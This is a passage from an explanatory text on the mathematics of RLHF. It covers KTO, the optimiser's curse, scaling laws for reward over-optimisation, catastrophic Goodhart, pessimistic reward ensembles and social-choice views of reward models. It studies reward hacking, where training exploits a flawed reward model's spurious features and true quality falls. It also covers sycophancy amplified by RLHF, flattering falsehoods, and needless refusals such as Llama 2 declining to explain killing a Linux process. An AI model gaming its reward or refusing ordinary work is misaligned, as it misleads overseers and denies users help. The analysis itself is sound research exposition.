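All of these objectives average something over answers. Psychologists have known for decades that people facing gambles do not behave as if they were averaging utilities. In prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive to further changes the farther they are from it, and feel losses more strongly than gains. With the median values from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, a gain of $z$ is worth $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of $z$ is worth $-2.25\,z^{0.88}$. If we leave aside the theory's adjustment of probabilities, a typical person would risk losing \$100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least \$251.

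Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on this idea. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation needs no comparisons. Each record is one answer with a label of desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs-up button. The implicit score is $s(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, as in DPO but without the factor $\beta$. The reference point $z_0$ is the current KL divergence, which is the average of $s$ over the model's own answers. Training maximises the total of

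$$v(y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(s(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - s(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}.\end{cases}$$

The logistic curve replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power functions because it is easier to optimise and also flattens out in both directions. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ allow for loss aversion.

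On one dataset, replacing DPO with this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. The model still scored 50.0% when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded one answer from every pair. Across models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that DPO succeeds partly because it already reflects human biases, using the rejected answer as the reference point for the chosen one.

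The results are good, but they provide little support for prospect theory. Loss aversion, the theory's most famous feature, is off by default because both weights equal 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that, after adjusting for the number of answers of each kind, desirable answers get 1 to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, whereas loss aversion would give undesirable answers more weight. When they gave undesirable answers twice the weight, close to the human figure of 2.25, accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. However, they say that weighting undesirable answers more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

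Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line reduced accuracy on the same reasoning tasks to 6.1%. This has a simpler explanation than human psychology. With a straight line, training can improve its objective without limit by pushing the probability of undesirable answers towards zero, and nothing prevents this from ruining the model. The logistic curve flattens out, so extreme examples stop affecting the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues observe that this makes the method ignore mislabelled data.

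It is also unclear whose gains and losses these are. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects saw sums of money and odds, but the "outcome" in this method is a change in the log-probability of a text, which no user perceives. Ethayarajh and colleagues drop the part of the theory about distorted probabilities because people do not see a language model's full distribution. They also write that a value function for monetary gambles is almost certainly wrong for text.

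Even with an accurate description of users, the developer still has to decide what to do. If users are loss-averse about answers, the developer might respect that, since a terrible explanation may do more harm than an excellent one does good. Or the developer might treat it as a bias to correct, as a financial adviser would with a client who refuses every fair bet.

Labels on single answers could still provide information that comparisons lack, since a thumbs-down can show that an answer is bad, not just worse than another. Most of the experiments didn't use this information, because Ethayarajh and colleagues created their labels by splitting existing pairs and calling every winner desirable.

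### Optimal for a reward, or aiming at it

The mathematics supports only the claim that the trained chatbot's policy is close to the one that maximises $J$, which is much weaker than the claim that the chatbot wants a high score. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the policy and the reward, not on the process inside the model that produces the answers. For example, a clerk following printed instructions to roll a die and give explanation A on a 1 or 2, B on a 3 or 4, and C on a 5 or 6 would implement the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ exactly.

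The same policy can also be optimal for different rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has, up to a constant for each prompt, the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. Conversely, any policy that gives some probability to the same answers as the reference policy is optimal for some reward, even if nobody trained it. The reference policy itself is optimal for a reward that scores every answer equally. If the reference probabilities of three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, giving each answer a probability of one third is optimal for the scores 0, 0.69 and 1.79 at $\beta = 1$, and for double those scores at $\beta = 2$. If the reference policy is uniform, the same policy is optimal for equal scores. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is true in the sense that one can compute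 a score from the model's probabilities, but that score doesn't establish what the model is trying to do.

The training process does not show whether the model chooses answers for their expected reward either. In reinforcement learning, the score determines how the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, but the model need not receive the score as an input or predict it. DPO uses no separate score. Training could still produce a model that represents something like the reward and picks answers because it predicts they will score well, or a model with a large set of habits that happened to score well on the training prompts. The two models might answer every training prompt identically and differ only in other situations, for instance when given evidence that a flattering falsehood would now score higher than the truth. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about the model's behaviour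 in new situations or about its internal workings.

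## Optimising a reward that may be wrong

So far we have treated the scores of the three Moon landing explanations as correct, but a reward model estimates scores from limited data and makes errors. Training favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The errors are therefore less likely to cancel out than if training treated all answers alike.

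### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler analysed this problem for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An analyst estimates the value of several investments, and the company chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen investment will on average be worth less than its estimate.

Suppose three explanations all have a true score of 1, and the reward model gives each of them either 0.5 or 1.5, independently and with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three is 1.5 unless all three get 0.5. That happens one time in eight, so the highest score averages 1.375. A developer who always picks the top-scoring explanation and trusts its score will therefore overestimate its true score by 0.375 on average.

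With normally distributed errors and equally good options, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options, 1.03 when there are four and 1.54 when there are ten. The overestimate keeps growing slowly as the number of options $n$ increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations, which is 3.7 for a thousand options.

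*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that works for any distribution of errors. Let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option with the highest true value. The estimate for $a$ is at least as high as the estimate for $b$, and the true value of $a$ is no higher than that of $b$, so the overestimate for $a$ is at least as large as the overestimate for $b$. Because all the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate for $b$ is zero on average, so the overestimate for $a$ is at least zero on average.

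The curse is weaker when the options differ clearly, because errors in the estimates then seldom change which one ranks highest. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54; if they are three apart, it falls to 0.07. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; a simulation error had made the original ones too small.) The curse is also weaker when the estimates share the same error. If a reward model overrates every explanation of the Moon landing by the same amount, the best one still scores highest.

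Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, then choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If true scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is the estimate divided by $1+s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the estimate's error. An answer with an estimated score of 3 and an error variance of 2 then has a posterior mean of 1.0, so it ranks below an answer with an estimated score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, whose posterior mean is 1.6. If all the errors had the same variance, the correction would lower the developer's expectations without changing the choice.

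Ben-Haim points out that the prior and the error variances are hard to obtain. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler and a paper published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the spread of all the options together. That works for a list of investments, but a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, and the ones found during training may be unlike any that labellers have compared.

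### Why the true score can fall

The simplest way to find answers that a reward model scores highly is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus an error, and the two are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of ten answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives it a learned score of $1.54 \cdot 1.41 = 2.18$. On average, half of that is error, so its true score averages only 1.09. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for this gap between learned and true scores, which also arises when an AI system tries several changes to itself and keeps the one that tests best.

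The developer gets half of the predicted improvement, and a longer search would raise the true score further. In this form, the optimiser's curse makes the gain smaller than predicted, but the true score can fall only if the errors are concentrated among the top-scoring answers.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model gives three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the third answer has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Among the two common answers, the better one gets the higher reward, so the reward model looks sound until training finds the third. Applying the formula for the best policy at smaller and smaller KL coefficients gives:

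| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first, as training replaces the second answer with the first, then falls as training replaces the first with the third. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward would see steady progress. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows more generally that best-of-$n$ sampling and training with a KL penalty both make an undesirable trait more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers, however rare it was to begin with.

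In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra report that practitioners commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. They list verbosity, hedging and needless refusals as signs of over-optimisation. For instance, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take many human judgements, because people would have to re-evaluate the policy at each stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million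 to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is better evidence than a good fit to data already in hand.

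They suggest that ordinary random error, as in the best-of-ten calculation, reduces $a$, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the decline, governed by $b$, mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, but the researchers tried only 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They also calculated that if a developer splits the same distance into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gain should increase by $b\,d \log k$, provided the constants stay the same from round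 to round. New comparisons thus counteract the decline but not the loss from random error.

The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score, so its effect was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

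The problem also arises without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

All of these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and its gold standard. They do not measure any gap between the gold standard and what people want, such as one caused by labellers misjudging an answer.

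### How far a given amount of data can take you

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the two constants depend on the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$.

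Their model has a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its answers are average. However a developer uses the data, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

This combines two separate limits. The first comes from the KL divergence. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality says that the gain cannot exceed

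$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t} \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big],$$

where $R$ is the true reward of an answer and $\mu$ is its mean. For normal rewards the second term is $t\sigma^2/2$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the total as small as possible, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Very good answers are so rare under the reference policy that favouring them uses up a lot of divergence.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to any one prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives an average result. The data can at most identify the best of the $2pM$ relevant answers, and the best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. If $p$ is 0.01, this limit is $2.5\sigma$ for a thousand comparisons and $4.5\sigma$ for a million,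 so a thousand times as much data less than doubles it.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come close to this ceiling by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair. In practice, the KL limit should grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they generated up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The same curve explained 98.9% and 97.2%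 for the larger proxies. When they made the gold model's choices noisy, which changed a third of the labels, it still explained about 95–96% for the two smaller proxies.

The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root did. The team also found each peak by consulting the gold model, which a developer cannot do, so the curve describes the best possible stopping point. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises between similar answers. The theory allows for this only through $p$, which the developer cannot measure directly.

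### When a KL penalty fails

The first of these limits relied on very high rewards being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when they are not in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Wealth and stock market returns are common examples, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

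The theorem applies when the reward depends only on the finished text and is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy. In that case, for any reward target, however high, and any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit.

The proof works by slightly raising the probability of extremely high-scoring answers. Suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. Giving answers with rewards above 1,000 a total probability of 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, at a divergence of 0.15. Giving those above one million a total of 0.001% adds the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0003. If rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, answers above 1,000 would practically never occur, and giving them a probability of 1% would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

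If true utility is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy cannot be much better than it, so the enormous reward must come almost entirely from error. No KL coefficient can prevent this, because the constant $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. A language model with a length limit can also give only finitely many answers, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, although they could come close in practice. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text from a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that this model would score too highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences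 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models, but a reward such as trading profit could well be heavy-tailed.

Light tails alone do not make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if utility is unbounded, utility and error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. Independence is the doubtful condition. Suppose utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers whose utility is between −1 and 1 but none on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of utility. But nearly all the highest scores belong to answers in that range with large positive errors, so selecting harder never pushes utility much above 1. Kwa and colleagues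 think a dependence of this kind explains the declines Gao and colleagues observed.

### Whether to penalise uncertainty

Developers can lower an answer's score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain. This safeguard, often called pessimism, is more targeted than the KL penalty. They can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores for the answer differ.

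Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for a single answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2, or a variance of about 4. Much of this disagreement arises because some models score every answer to a prompt higher than others do, which is harmless because it doesn't change the gaps between answers. The gap between a good and a bad answer varied less, with an average variance of 2.37 for ordinary chat and 0.09 for reasoning problems.

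Decision theory offers a surprisingly strong argument against pessimism. Suppose the developer's beliefs about each reward are correct given the evidence, and let $\mu(y)$ be the mean of those beliefs for answer $y$. The expected reward of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\Big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\mu(y).$$

The variance does not appear, so an expected utility maximiser with these beliefs should use the mean. Penalising uncertainty would lower the expected result. Over-optimisation can't occur, because the average of $\mu$ is an accurate forecast of the true reward for every policy. Aouad and colleagues use this kind of proxy to prove that their ceiling is nearly reachable.

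One reply is that a reward model's score, or the average of several models' scores, isn't a posterior mean. This is true, and it explains why lowering uncertain high scores often helps. But it supports Smith and Winkler's correction, which moves uncertain scores towards the prior mean, lowering high scores and raising low ones such as −3. Pessimism lowers both, so this argument supports it only for high scores, and only as a rough substitute for the right correction.

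Banerjee and colleagues instead minimise risk, which they define as the probability that the new policy is no better than the reference policy. They prove that, for small updates and normally distributed reward errors, the penalty that minimises this risk depends on the variances and correlations of the errors. In a simulation with three answers, taking the variances into account reduced the chance that the new policy was worse than the reference from 39% to 0.15%. A developer who would have to withdraw a bad model might reasonably care about this probability, but it doesn't reflect the size of gains and losses. A policy certain to gain 0.01 would count as safer than one with a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 0.1.

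A third justification is that the developer does not trust the beliefs themselves. The ten reward models might be too similar, or their scores might not follow the assumed distribution. Guarding against these errors is coherent, but it departs from maximising expected utility under one set of beliefs, and someone has to decide how much expected quality to give up for it.

### The adversary behind pessimistic scores

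Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, express this distrust as a game. Let $p$ be the developer's beliefs about the reward $r$ of one answer. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$. The answer's effective reward is the worst the adversary can do:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}.$$

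This is the developer's own problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form, $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta} / \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log(Q^*/p) = -r - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The average of the left-hand side under $Q^*$ is the adversary's cost. When we add the expected reward, the two terms in $r$ cancel, leaving

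$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$. An answer whose reward has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has an effective reward of $2 - 1 = 1.00$. An answer whose reward has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.3 has a higher effective reward, $1.5 - 0.09 = 1.41$. If the reference policy gave both answers equally often, training on the means would favour the first by 2.7 to 1, while training on the effective rewards would favour the second by about 2.3 to 1.

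This reversal depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the effective rewards are 1.50 and 1.46, so the first answer again scores higher. $\beta$ sets both the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and the adversary's penalty for changing the beliefs. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these roles are distinct and say they use one number for simplicity. They present the resulting formula as a principled default with nothing to tune, but a developer who chose $\beta$ to set the first penalty has no reason to think it suits the second.

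The same paper also shows that pessimism comes from the adversary, not from uncertainty itself. If we treat RLHF as Bayesian inference and average the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards, the effective reward becomes $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, or $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for normal beliefs. This gives the first answer 3.00. With the same beliefs, it gets 2 if the developer maximises expected reward and 1.00 if the developer guards against an adversary.

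For a group of reward models, often called an ensemble, the beliefs $p$ give each model's score equal weight. Suppose four models give an answer 3 and a fifth gives it −2. The pessimistic formula yields:

| $\beta$ | Effective reward |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 |

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing the beliefs rises, so the adversary changes them less and the result approaches the average score, 2. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest-scoring model, and the result approaches its score, −2. Two rules that developers already used, averaging the models' scores and taking the worst one, are therefore the extremes of this formula. A third existing rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. This is the formula for normally distributed beliefs, except that the multiple can be chosen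 freely.

That third rule can go wrong with scores as lopsided as these. The sample variance is 5, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the rule gives $2 - 5 = -3$, lower than any of the five models' scores. The variance estimate from five models is also poor, with a typical error of about 71% even when the scores are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small.

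None of these rules can correct an error that all the models share. If all five learned to favour longer answers from the same comparisons, they may all give a padded answer a score of 3. The variance is then zero, and the average, the worst case and everything in between are all 3.

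## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

All of these safeguards assume that each answer has one true score to estimate. If labellers want different things, no such score exists, and the reward model has to combine their judgements. Suppose a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the possible answers are recipes for steak, mushroom risotto and salad. Meat-eaters, who make up 60% of the labellers, rank them in that order. The other 40% are vegetarians, who put risotto first, salad second and steak last. The labellers make no mistakes, and their preferences are complete and transitive, but the reward model has to give each recipe a single score.

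Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule. A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons has chosen an aggregation rule, usually without intending to.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting method in which voters rank the candidates and a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. An answer's *Borda score* puts the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1, as the chance that a random labeller prefers the answer to another one drawn at random.

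| Recipe | Preferred to steak | Preferred to risotto | Preferred to salad | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Risotto | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The last column is the best Bradley–Terry fit to these win rates. Like the Borda scores, it ranks risotto first, although most labellers prefer steak to risotto. The fitted model predicts that risotto would beat steak 58% of the time.

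The two orders always agree if labellers compare every pair equally often and each answer can have its own score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labellers who prefer $y$ to $z$. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The score $r(y)$ appears in the terms where $y$ wins and in those where it loses. Differentiating both and using $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$ gives

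$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the best fit this is zero, so each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. We can add $\tfrac12 = \sigma(0)$ to both sides, as if $y$ had tied with itself:

$$\tfrac12 + \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

With $n$ answers, the left side is $\tfrac12$ plus $(n-1)$ times the Borda score. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

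Zermelo had the key equation in 1929, but he assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, which the proof doesn't require. The Borda order also determines which answers the chatbot's training boosts most. Under the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies an answer's probability by a larger factor when its reward is higher, so risotto, which has the highest reward, gets the largest factor.

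Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable. Risotto is nobody's last choice, which is a good reason to serve it at a dinner party. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that the rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The rule also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If the meat-eaters claimed to prefer salad to risotto, risotto's Borda score would fall to 0.40 and steak would come first.

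### Context the reward model never sees

The reward model in this example isn't given the labeller's diet, which explains the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the labeller's identity or mood, or the instructions they were following. An answer $y$ has utility $u(y,z)$ in context $z$, and its expected utility is the average over contexts.

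If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's utility, the fitted scores still rank the answers by expected utility, under mild conditions on the noise. Careless slips might add noise of this kind, but diet does not, because it affects the utility of steak much more than that of salad. The fitted scores can also get the order wrong even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher expected utility in every pair. If the meat-eaters care enough about steak, it has the highest expected utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the other two dishes, yet the fitted reward still puts risotto first.

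Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical case in a public dataset from Anthropic. Labellers chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half, but the reward model is trained without information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a developer could not simply use that one. These figures describe the reward models' scores, and the researchers did not train chatbots with these models.

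The hidden context can also be an event. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a cube past a fragile object. A truthful judge sees the outcome and says which of two descriptions is closer to it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these verdicts may not recover how often each outcome occurs.

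For example, suppose the cube ends up on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins if the cube went left, and "middle" wins if it went right, because the middle is closer to the right than the left is. All three options therefore win half their comparisons, and the fit gives each a probability of 1/3.

The experiment had 12 possible outcomes, and the researchers calculated their true frequencies from 80 combinations of friction, delay and measurement error. Before Bradley–Terry training, the model's estimate of accident risk was off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. A method that used the same comparisons but was given the judge's rule moved at most 1.4 points, so the comparisons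 did contain the information needed to avoid this error. With the old safety threshold, the distorted model rejected too many safe pushes, though the loss fell to less than one point of utility per decision once the team removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list. The study covers one task and one model, but the calculation behind it doesn't depend on either. The study also shows how much the Borda theorem depends on evenly chosen pairs. Most candidates here came from the model's own predictions, and even the order of the fitted scores differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

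### A strong minority against a mild majority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. The other users may need that information to be able to afford college.

Suppose answer A leaves the grant out and answer B includes it. A group of 70% prefer A by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 5. With a choice sharpness of 1, people in the first group choose A 73.1% of the time and people in the second group 0.7% of the time. Overall, A wins

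$$0.7 \cdot 0.731 + 0.3 \cdot 0.007 = 0.514$$

of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward, by 0.055. But the average utility of A minus that of B is $0.7 \cdot 1 - 0.3 \cdot 5 = -0.8$, which favours B.

A better algorithm would not help, because a population in which A really is better on average can produce the same win rate. If everybody in a second population prefers A by 0.055, A also wins 51.4% of comparisons, so any method that uses only the win rate must treat the two populations alike. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that with just two kinds of labeller and two answers, the error in the estimated average can be as large as you like, even with unlimited data. In the first population, raising the minority's preference from 5 units to 500 lowers A's win rate only from 51.4% to 51.2%.

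The win rate loses information about average utility because the link function is curved. The win rate is the average of $F(d)$ over labellers, where $d$ is a labeller's utility gap and $F$ is the link function. If $F$ were a straight line, $F(d) = \tfrac12 + kd$, the win rate would be $\tfrac12$ plus $k$ times the average gap, and the answer with the higher average utility would always win more than half the time. With any other shape, a one-unit change in the gap moves the win rate more at some gaps than at others, so the win rate does not determine the average. The logistic curve is nearly flat beyond a gap of 5, so the minority's extra 495 units hardly change the win rate. Developers cannot fix this by choosing a straight line, because the link function describes how labellers behave. A straight line is also impossible for large gaps, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

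*The Sign Estimator* describes the same bias as an unequal weighting of people's preferences. If rewards are linear in an answer's features, and the differences between paired answers are normally distributed, the standard fit is a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.197 when a person's utilities for the two answers differ by 1, and 0.007 when they differ by 5, so the people who are surest count least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this isn't always bad, because a system that gave extreme preferences full weight could end up serving a few fanatics.

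### Whether utilities can be added

The claim that B is better rests on adding up the utilities of different people. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

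$$W = \sum_i w_i\,u_i + c.$$

If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that the group's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes both the list and the group's utility in the same proportions. A function that preserves mixtures in this way is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

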